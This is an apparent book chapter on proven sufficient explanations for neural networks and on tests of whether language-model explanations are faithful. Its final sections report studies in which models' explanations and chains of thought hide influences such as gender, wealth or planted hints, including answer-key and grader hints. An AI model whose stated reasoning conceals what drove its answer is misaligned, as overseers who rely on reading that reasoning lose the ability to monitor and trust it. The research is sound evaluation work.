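With the lender's four features, anyone can check an explanation by listing the applicants it covers. An image with 784 pixels has far too many variations to list, so an exact explanation of a neural network needs a verifier, which can check a whole region of inputs at once.

### Checking one set

To check a set $S$, we ask the verifier for an input that refutes it:

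$$\exists x:\ \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \wedge f(x) \neq f(v).$$

If the verifier finds such an input, that input is a counterexample, and $S$ isn't sufficient. If the verifier proves that none exists, $S$ is sufficient. For A and {income, guarantor}, it would return the applicant with no job and a past default. For A and {income, employment}, it would prove that no counterexample exists.

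Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, which add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on, the scores are linear in the input, and looking for an input in another class is easy. But forty neurons have about a trillion on/off combinations. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe how most modern verifiers deal with this in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The verifier picks a neuron, considers both cases, and splits each case again on another neuron. At every step it computes bounds on the outputs and abandons a branch as soon as the bounds rule out another class.

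Sometimes the bounds settle the question without any splitting. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. Two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$. The first class scores $h_1 + h_2$ and the second scores $h_1 - h_2$. For the instance (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4.

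Suppose we keep $x_1$ and free $x_2$. Then $h_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The first class scores at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, so $x_1$ alone is sufficient. If we instead keep $x_2$ and free $x_1$, the same arithmetic gives ranges of 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9. They overlap, which proves nothing, because the calculation treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary separately and so can make the ranges too wide. An exact search has to decide. (In this case $x_2$ isn't sufficient, because the two scores are equal when $x_1$ is 0.)

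### The deletion algorithm

A verifier only checks sets that someone proposes. The standard way to find a sufficient reason, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied to neural networks in 2019, is to start with every feature and remove what the proof doesn't need:

1. Let $S$ contain all the features.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether $S$ is still sufficient without it.
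3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove the feature. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after testing every feature once.

The table shows two runs on A.

| Test | Starting with income | Starting with the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | remove income | remove guarantor |
| 2 | remove employment | remove default |
| 3 | keep guarantor | keep income |
| 4 | keep default | keep employment |
| Result | {guarantor, default} | {income, employment} |

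After two removals in the left-hand run, the approval depends on the guarantor and the clean record, and removing either one allows a refusal. Which of A's two sufficient reasons the lender reports depends only on which feature is tested first. If income is removed first, for example, the guarantor and the clean record both have to stay, whatever the order of the remaining tests.

The algorithm's final set $S$ stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The algorithm kept each feature $i$ in $S$ because, when it tested $i$, the current set $T$ was not sufficient without it. The algorithm never puts a feature back, so $T$ contained all of $S$, and $S$ without $i$ is a subset of $T$ without $i$. Every subset of an insufficient set is insufficient, so $S$ without $i$ is insufficient too, which makes $S$ a sufficient reason.

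For $n$ features, the algorithm calls the verifier $n$ times. The set is sufficient at every step, so a user can stop early and still have a correct explanation, though perhaps a longer one than necessary. If the verifier runs out of time on a call, the algorithm keeps the feature being tested, so the final set is still sufficient but may contain features that could have been removed.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

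Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, give a small network with three yes/no inputs, all set to 1. The first two inputs together guarantee the class, and both are needed for that guarantee, so the deletion algorithm could return this pair even though the third input guarantees the class alone. To be sure of finding the smallest set, a program may have to compare a huge number of candidates. The difficulty depends on the classifier.

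For a decision tree, we can easily check a set by seeing whether the instance's fixed values block the path to every leaf that gives another class. Finding a sufficient reason therefore takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the most similar example in its training data. Suppose the features are yes/no and similarity means the number of features that match. To test a set, take each training example from another class and copy its values into the free features. Each copied value brings the input one step closer to that example and at most one step closer to any other, so no other choice gives the example a better chance of being the nearest. One test per example settles the question,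 and the deletion algorithm again runs in polynomial time. (When several neighbours vote, this shortcut fails, because the input has to be close to several examples at once.)

The smallest set is hard to find here too. Suppose the training data contain the instance itself and some examples from another class, each differing from the instance in exactly two features. If ties go to the instance's class, a set is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from each of those pairs. Choosing the fewest features that do this is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

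For neural networks, checking whether even one set is sufficient is coNP-complete, because finding an input that refutes it is NP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, here a single input in another class, but a "yes" answer may not. The deletion algorithm makes up to $n$ of these checks. Finding the smallest sufficient set is a problem in a harder class, Σ₂ᵖ, which involves deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a small set of features, and the responses are all the ways of filling in the rest.

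| Classifier | Checking one set | Finding a sufficient reason | Finding the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| one nearest neighbour, yes/no features | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| neural network | coNP-complete | up to $n$ coNP questions | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

### Speeding up the search with contrastive sets

Every sufficient set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, so a program can use small contrastive sets to identify features it must keep. Small contrastive sets are also quick to find. To check whether one pixel alone can change the class, the verifier fixes all the others, and a query with one free feature is usually fast.

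Bassan and Katz run two searches in parallel. One is the deletion algorithm, which tests the features that look least important first. The other looks for single features, and then pairs, that can change the class. The single features have to stay in the explanation, so the deletion algorithm can skip them. Once it frees one member of a pair, the other has to stay, so it can skip that one too. In A's case, freeing income means that the guarantor and the clean record have to stay, which leaves only employment to test.

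The pairs also give a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. A's four contrastive sets are all pairs, and no single feature belongs to all four, so every sufficient set has at least two features. The deletion algorithm finds one with two, so that set is as small as possible. We can show this without comparing all the sufficient sets, the step that makes the general problem hard. When the size of the set found and the lower bound differ, their ratio limits how much larger the set can be than the smallest one. For example, if the set has seven features and the lower bound is five, the set is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest one.

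Two further shortcuts save queries. If the features are ranked well, those at the bottom can probably all be freed, so the program tries to free many of them in one query and halves the group if that fails. When a query fails, the verifier also returns an input in another class. The program gives the freed features that input's values and then varies each remaining feature alone. Any feature that can change the class this way has to stay in the explanation.

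Bassan and Katz tested this on two networks, each with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and about 24,000 weights. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They used the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident, and allowed an hour per image. On the digits, their method settled the status of 40.4% more pixels on average than the plain deletion algorithm, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. After an hour, explanations were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size for digits and 1.19 times for clothes.

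### How far the proofs scale

An hour is a long time for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and larger networks take much longer. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, timed the standard method on a credit dataset with 14 features. It took 32 seconds in total to explain a fixed set of instances for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. With three such layers it took 150 seconds, and with four it took 6,156 seconds, about 190 times as long as with two.

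Several groups have tried to make each query faster. Queiroz and colleagues split a feature's range in half and prove the claim for each half. Within a half, some neurons may always be on or always be off, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. They split up to three randomly chosen features, which gives up to eight parts. For the four-layer networks, this cut the time by 37% on the credit data and by 40% on heart-disease data, but three splits increased the time on two of the five datasets. Splitting never reduced the time for the two-layer networks.

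Gomes and colleagues calculate simple bounds before each query and call the solver only if the bounds don't settle the answer. Their networks had 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 neurons. For the largest digit network with 64 inputs, the total time for 180 images fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For the largest MNIST network, the time for 20 images fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. The reported solver time on that MNIST network dropped to 0.13 seconds, so nearly all the remaining time must have been spent calculating bounds and rewriting constraints. A better implementation might remove much of it. Many of the smaller networks took longer to explain with this method.

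A verifier can also save work by reusing what it has already proved. If it proves that a combination of neurons being on and off is impossible, that combination remains impossible in any later query that fixes more features. Elsaleh and colleagues store these impossible combinations, called conflicts, and reuse them. The gain for explanations was small. Out of 1,000 traffic-sign images from the German benchmark GTSRB, only 70 produced conflicts that the program could reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 849 to 844 features, although the program reached small sets sooner. Their headline speed-up of 1.9 times comes from a different task.

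A verifier can also check a smaller network in place of the original. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons to build a reduced network whose sufficient sets are guaranteed to be sufficient for the original too. If the reduced network is too crude for the proofs they need, they enlarge it step by step.

#### Freeing many features at once

The other approach is to make fewer queries. VeriX, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for explanations that hold for small changes to the free pixels. Its successor VeriX+ uses binary search to free whole groups of pixels with one query. Both still depend on the order in which they test the pixels.

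Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, try to remove that dependence. They can't simply test every feature separately and free all those that pass, as A's case shows: each of A's four features passes alone, and freeing them all allows a refusal. What they use instead is a bound that adds up. For each rival class $i$, they calculate how far its score is certain to stay behind the score of the original class, which acts as a budget $b_i$. They also calculate the most that freeing feature $j$ could add to the rival's score, which is a cost $c_{ij}$. Freeing a group $F$ is safe if

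$$\sum_{j \in F} c_{ij} \le b_i \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

In one example, the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and three features have costs of (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). The program first frees the third feature because it uses the smallest share of any budget. It can then free the first, for total costs of 5 and 11. Freeing the second as well would bring the cost for the first rival to 12, which is over budget, so it stays fixed for now. The program then recalculates the bounds for the smaller remaining problem, where they are often tighter, and tries again.

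The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on fully connected and convolutional networks. Each cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time in seconds. The last column shows the results of running FAME and then using VeriX+ to remove features that FAME couldn't.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 | 224 / 13.7 |
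| digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 | 114 / 33.8 |
| traffic signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 | 333 / 9.3 |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 | 322 / 138.1 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ every time and gave smaller sets on three of the four networks. VeriX+ removes features until no more can be removed, but the resulting set may still be far from the smallest, so FAME can find a smaller one. However, the networks were tiny, and the fully connected ones had two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The guarantees are also narrow, since each pixel outside the explanation could change by at most 5% of its range for digits and 1% for traffic signs.

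Boumazouza and colleagues also tested the methods on ResNet-2B, a residual network with five convolutional layers that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Its largest layer has about 100,000 weights. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished in about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, with pixels allowed to change by at most 2/255. After repeated rounds, it freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. For the complete procedure, which adds a further step, the paper reports only 241 free pixels and doesn't explain the drop. In both cases, more than half of the pixels stayed fixed, and there was no proof that the set was minimal.

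So as of March 2026, computing proven minimal explanations was infeasible for a network of this size, even when the free pixels could change only by tiny amounts. Widely used photograph classifiers have millions of weights, and large language models have billions. These experiments give no reason to think that exact proofs for such models are close.

### Models that make the test easier

Because proofs for ordinary networks take so much computation, an alternative is to design networks that output their own explanations. Bassan, Eliav and Gur's 2025 networks output a set of features in the same run as the classification, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation. But the training only makes a set likely to be sufficient under the replacement rule it used, and some sets fail. A verifier could check one of these sets with a single query, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one per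 feature, but even a single exact query takes too much computation for the networks they trained on ImageNet photographs.

A neural additive model restricts the network itself. It gives every feature its own small network and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

with the answer "yes" when $s(x) \ge 0$. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that for these models even the smallest sufficient set is within reach. Take an instance $v$ with the answer "yes", and let $\Delta_i$ be the most that the score can fall when feature $i$ varies within the permitted range. No feature affects what another contributes, so the worst cases can all happen together and their effects add up. A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when

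$$\sum_{i \notin S} \Delta_i \le s(v).$$

To get the smallest set, we free features in order of their possible falls, smallest first, and stop before the total exceeds the score. Suppose the score is 5 and the possible falls are 1, 1, 2 and 5. We can free the first three features, for a total of 4, and the explanation is the fourth feature alone. But if the deletion algorithm tested the fourth feature first, it would free that feature, bringing the total to 5, and return the other three as the explanation.

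The program doesn't need the exact value of each $\Delta_i$, only the order. It narrows the range of possible falls for each feature until the ranges no longer overlap, which it can do for all the features in parallel. A binary search then finds the cut-off with a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features. In experiments, this took less time than the deletion algorithm, even though the deletion algorithm is designed for an easier task. Bassan and colleagues add that people usually read additive models from plots of the individual functions, which can mislead because a plot based on sampled points may miss a narrow dip deep enough to change the class.

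#### What interactions cost

An additive model can't represent the lender's rule, however large its small networks are. The lender approves someone who has an income, a job, a past default and no guarantor. It also approves someone who has only a guarantor and a clean record. It refuses B, who has only a job and a clean record, and it refuses someone with an income, a guarantor, a past default and no job. In each pair, every feature is 0 for one applicant and 1 for the other, so an additive model would give both pairs the same total score. The totals can't be equal, because the model must score approved applicants at zero or above and refused applicants below zero.

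The obvious fix is to let some of the small networks read several features at once. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest sufficient set then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as it is for an unrestricted network, even when each small network reads at most a fixed number of features.

They recover efficient methods in two situations. One is when the groups of features overlap very little. The lender's rule is an example, because we can write it as $IE + G(1-D) - \tfrac12 \ge 0$, with income and employment in one group, the guarantor and default record in another, and no features in common. A's score is 1.5. Freeing one group can lower the score only to 0.5, so the classification stays the same, but freeing both can lower it to -0.5, which changes the classification.

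The other situation uses a stricter test, strong sufficiency, in which a shared free feature can take a different value in each small network. Suppose three yes/no features have the values 1, 0 and 1, and only the second is free. One small network reads the first two features, and outputs −2 if the second is 0 and 3 if it is 1. Another reads the last two, and outputs 3 if the second is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 whichever value the second feature has, so the first and third features are sufficient. But the set fails the stricter test, because the second feature can be 0 in the first network and 1 in the other, which gives a total of −4.

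A set that passes the stricter test is always sufficient, but the smallest set that passes may be larger than the smallest sufficient set. The advantage is that the worst cases add up again, and a standard optimiser can search for the smallest set that passes. Across nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues report much smaller explanations than the deletion algorithm gave, and higher accuracy than purely additive models. These benefits depend on being able to choose the model, so they aren't available to an auditor who has to examine an ordinary network.

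### Whether a large proven set is useful

A proof that 844 of the 1,024 pixels in a traffic-sign image guarantee its class doesn't help a person see what the network recognised. One response is to group neighbouring pixels and keep or free each group as a whole. When Bassan and Katz did this, every run finished within the hour. They judged the results easier to understand but didn't test this on users. The sets also contained more pixels, because a whole group has to stay if any part of it matters.

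A set can also be large for different reasons. The network may be so fragile that changing a few scattered pixels alters the class, or the program may have tested the features in a bad order, run out of time, or used loose bounds. These cases can't be distinguished from the set alone, but a lower bound on the smallest possible size helps. On the pictures of clothes, explanations were on average at most 1.19 times the smallest possible size, so a better search couldn't have made them much smaller. Their size was mostly due to the network, which is useful to know when deciding whether to rely on it.

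Large sets are most useful to a person who cares about the features left out. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's gender could have changed a decision can fix every other feature and free only gender. If the verifier proves that the class stays the same, the decision was unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. This takes a single query with one free feature, the kind that verifiers usually answer fastest. The resulting explanation contains every feature except gender, so it is useless for explaining why the applicant was refused.

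## Explanations written by language models

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary sentences. No verifier can yet prove whether gender affects such a model's answers, but anyone can test this by changing the gender in a question and asking again. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They described two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and asked which was more qualified. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. They then swapped the genders and left the rest of the question unchanged. The model now chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

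The claim about free features also applies to such cases. If an explanation doesn't mention a feature of the prompt, the text given to the model, changing that feature should leave the answer the same. This is harder to test than the lender's rule because a prompt has no fixed list of features. Gender, for example, can be expressed by words such as "man", "he" and perhaps a first name, and someone has to decide which words count. The model's answers can also vary from run to run, so "the same answer" has to mean that each answer appears in roughly the same share of runs before and after the change. Leaving gender out of an explanation also isn't the same as stating that gender was irrelevant.

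### Highlighted words

Earlier work on text mostly avoided these problems by testing rationales, which are parts of the input highlighted as the grounds for a classification. Each word is either in the rationale or outside it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked such passages, and proposed two scores for rationales. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original class when it reads the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

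$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone keep the probability up, and high comprehensiveness, because the rest of the text doesn't. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative with probability 0.95. With only the words "dull" and "predictable" the probability is 0.90, and without them it is 0.40. The sufficiency is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness is 0.55.

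A correct sufficient reason can score poorly on comprehensiveness. Applicant A's income and job guarantee approval, but A also qualifies without them. If "removing" a feature means giving it the opposite value, highlighting income and job gives a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is poor. Low comprehensiveness may therefore mean only that the decision had another sufficient reason.

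DeYoung and colleagues used the scores, averaged over rationales of different lengths, to compare several ways of ranking the words in film reviews. In the table, "attention" means the weights a network uses to combine information from different words.

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
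| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the words people had marked, but LIME did better on both tests of the model's behaviour. An explanation can look right to people and still be a poorer guide to what the model does. (Both scores rely on deleting words, so some of the drop in probability may come from the unfamiliar look of the remaining text.)

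### Inserting a word

A written explanation can refer to things that aren't in the input, so there may be no words to delete. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert words instead. Their program looks for insertions that change the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the inserted words. If it doesn't, the explanation fails, because removing those words would restore the old answer.

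In one example, the model compared a sentence about a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the second might or might not be true. When the program changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model answered that the two sentences contradicted each other. Its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it didn't mention the colour.

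The researchers ran this test on small models they had trained to give answers with explanations. Among the inputs where an insertion changed the answer, 41% to 88% of the explanations left out the inserted words, depending on the dataset and the type of model. These figures don't show how often explanations fail on ordinary inputs, because the program was searching for failures.

Atanasova and colleagues also ran a test closer to that of a sufficient set. They kept only the reasons in the explanation and discarded the rest of the input. One model had explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. Given only the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second follows from the first. On a dataset of common-sense questions, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test.

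#### Explanations that mention everything

An explanation that copies out the whole input always passes the insertion test, because it can't leave out the inserted word. To deal with this, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, ask whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence. They measure the effect of an insertion by how far it moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

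$$\text{effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion. They then calculate the correlation between this effect and whether the explanation mentions the word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) replaces the effect with a simple yes or no for whether the answer changed, and finds that this version gives similar results.

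In the simple version, suppose 20 out of 100 inserted words change the answer, and two models' explanations each mention 15 of those 20. Both models have a failure rate of 25% on the insertion test. But the first model's explanations also mention 25 of the 80 words that made no difference, while the second's mention 60. The correlation is about 0.36 for the first model and 0 for the second, because the second model's explanations mention three quarters of the inserted words whether or not they change the answer.

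Siegel and colleagues found a real case of this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Its explanations failed the insertion test less often on multiple-choice questions (24%) than on sentence pairs (29%), but the correlation was also much lower (0.08 compared with 0.41). The explanations of the multiple-choice answers tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words anyway.

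Siegel and colleagues also report an objection from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), a review of tests of this kind. In it, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that many of these tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, and don't reveal how the model reached its answer. This is a good reason not to treat an explanation that passes as a description of the model's inner workings, but it matters less for the claim about free features, which concerns only inputs and outputs.

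### Changing a whole concept

The influence that people worry about is usually a concept such as gender or wealth, which a single inserted adjective may not capture. Matton and colleagues therefore test whole concepts:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions in which one concept is different or missing.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with explanations.
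3. The effect of a concept is the average distance between the answers to the original question and the answers to the changed versions.
4. The mention rate of a concept is the share of explanations that present it as a reason.
5. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between effects and mention rates.

The distance in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)},$$

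where $P$ gives the share of each answer to the original question and $P'$ the share after the change. In the nursing example, the 54-year-old's share rose from 0.26 to 0.70 and the other candidate's fell from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect of swapping the genders is then $0.70\ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30\ln(0.30/0.74)$, or about 0.42, while the mention rate is 0. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts in other questions.

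They applied the method to 30 questions that Miles Turpin and colleagues had adapted in 2023 to bring out social bias. Each question is about two people from different social groups and includes weak evidence that a model could use to justify a biased choice. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent.

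GPT-4o almost always answered that it was impossible to tell. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help, so the ambiguity of the question can't have been the only reason for its original answer. They suggest that developers had trained the model to avoid answers that might be harmful. That may be a good policy, but the explanations didn't mention it.

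By contrast, when the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man who asked for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. Its explanations again left out wealth.

Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence, since the range for GPT-3.5 alone is 0.42 to 1.00. On questions from medical licensing exams, they scored lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. In one case about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

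These omissions are stronger evidence than the cases where explanations cite a concept with little effect, because the method changes only one concept at a time. If a language model applied the lender's rule to A, the method would find no effect for the income or the job, although the two together guarantee approval. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

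### Hints that change the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to read it to monitor what influences a model, which works only if the chain of thought includes those influences. Turpin and colleagues had already shown that it may not. They gave models prompts with built-in biases, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the option the prompt favoured, but their chains of thought didn't mention the bias.

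Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind on two reasoning models in 2025. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space can't explain the omissions. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

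Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. He then measured

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

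One kind of hint only reordered the options and seldom worked, so Young left it out of the main results. The other five kinds influenced 10,276 answers. Young judged the reasoning in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Second, a keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the hint in typical words, and three other language models judged the rest.

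| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and three models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| a professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| the question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| this answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |
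| all five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

By Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, the claim failed in about three out of ten cases, because the hint had changed the answer and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. The rate at which individual models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

The choice of judge makes a large difference to the rates. The two methods disagree most about the professor hint, perhaps because a chain of thought can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is also nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model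 may explain the difference. The rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model. The newest models Young tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the rates vary so much that they are a poor guide to later models.

The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. In a rougher count of keywords alone, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who sees only the final answer may get an explanation that fails the test even when the chain of thought passes.

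#### Other comparisons

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention cues in the prompt significantly more often than ordinary language models, even after accounting for false positives. But the kind of hint can matter more than the model. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

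Inserted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful explanations in models' answers to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were again generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

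We can also ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer, then check it by giving the edited input back to the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) prompts a model to reverse the sentiment of a text with as few edits as possible. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model that had correctly solved a math problem had to rewrite it so that the answer would be 25. When given the rewritten problem, the model answered 26.

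The check should take place in a new conversation, because that paper also found that leaving the first answer and the edit request in the conversation strongly affected the model's next answer.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the edits are as small as possible. They used questions with only two to four features, such as whether a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors costs more than $1.5 million. They asked seven models about every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, to find the nearest input that would change each answer.

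When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the edits nearly always changed the model's answer but were far too large. Those from OpenAI's o3 always changed the answer, but on house prices they were larger than necessary by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance. To raise a price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. That edit works, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about where the model's answer changes.

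When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the edits usually failed. On a task about people's incomes, the average success rate across the models fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that worked were close to the smallest possible, but even with this prompt the models found an exact minimum only 15% of the time on average across all three tasks.

Mayne and colleagues tested some possible reasons for the failures. To check whether the models answered inconsistently near the boundary, they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. To check whether the models could compare distances, they had o3 choose the closest of four inputs, and it was correct in all 1,000 trials. They also read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited input.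 Instructing the model to make this prediction raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report better results with ordinary text. They asked ten older open-weight models to make the smallest edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences that would change the models' own answers. For film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across the whole study, each doubling in model size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

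The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Changing "dull" to "engaging" moves a review well past the classification boundary, so a model can succeed without knowing where that boundary is. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but they couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Mayne and colleagues were able to check this, and they found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance.

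Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to first list the words responsible for the answer, then change only those words. The edits usually matched the evidence people had marked more closely, but they didn't reliably change the answer more often. For the largest Qwen model, the share of edits that changed the answer on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. As with attention, an explanation's agreement with people was weak evidence of what the model does.

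### Objections to the tests

It is hard to change exactly one concept in a text. If someone deletes the age of a patient who collapsed at cheerleading practice, the model can still infer that she is young, and age may wrongly seem to have no effect. An edit can also change more than the intended concept, but this undermines the test only if the edit alters something the explanation mentioned. If the edit changes two concepts that the explanation doesn't mention and the answer changes, the explanation still fails, because it left out something that affected the answer.

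Atanasova and colleagues raise the related worry that an inserted word may affect the answer by making the model focus on another part of the input. They reply that the explanation should still mention the word, since inserting it changed the answer. This reply is correct for the claim about free features, because that claim doesn't depend on how a change takes effect. Siegel and colleagues reduce the number of nonsensical edits by having a language model rate the insertions and keeping only the most sensible 20%.

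Chance is a more serious problem for tests that compare two single answers. A model that is almost evenly split between two options may switch by chance, and then the explanation has left nothing out. Young's test compares one answer without a hint and one with it. He used settings that reduce random variation, but some switches may still have had little to do with the hint. Asking the original question several more times would show how often the model reaches the hinted answer without the hint. Matton and colleagues have this kind of control because they collected 50 answers per question, and the swing in the nursing example is much too large to be chance.

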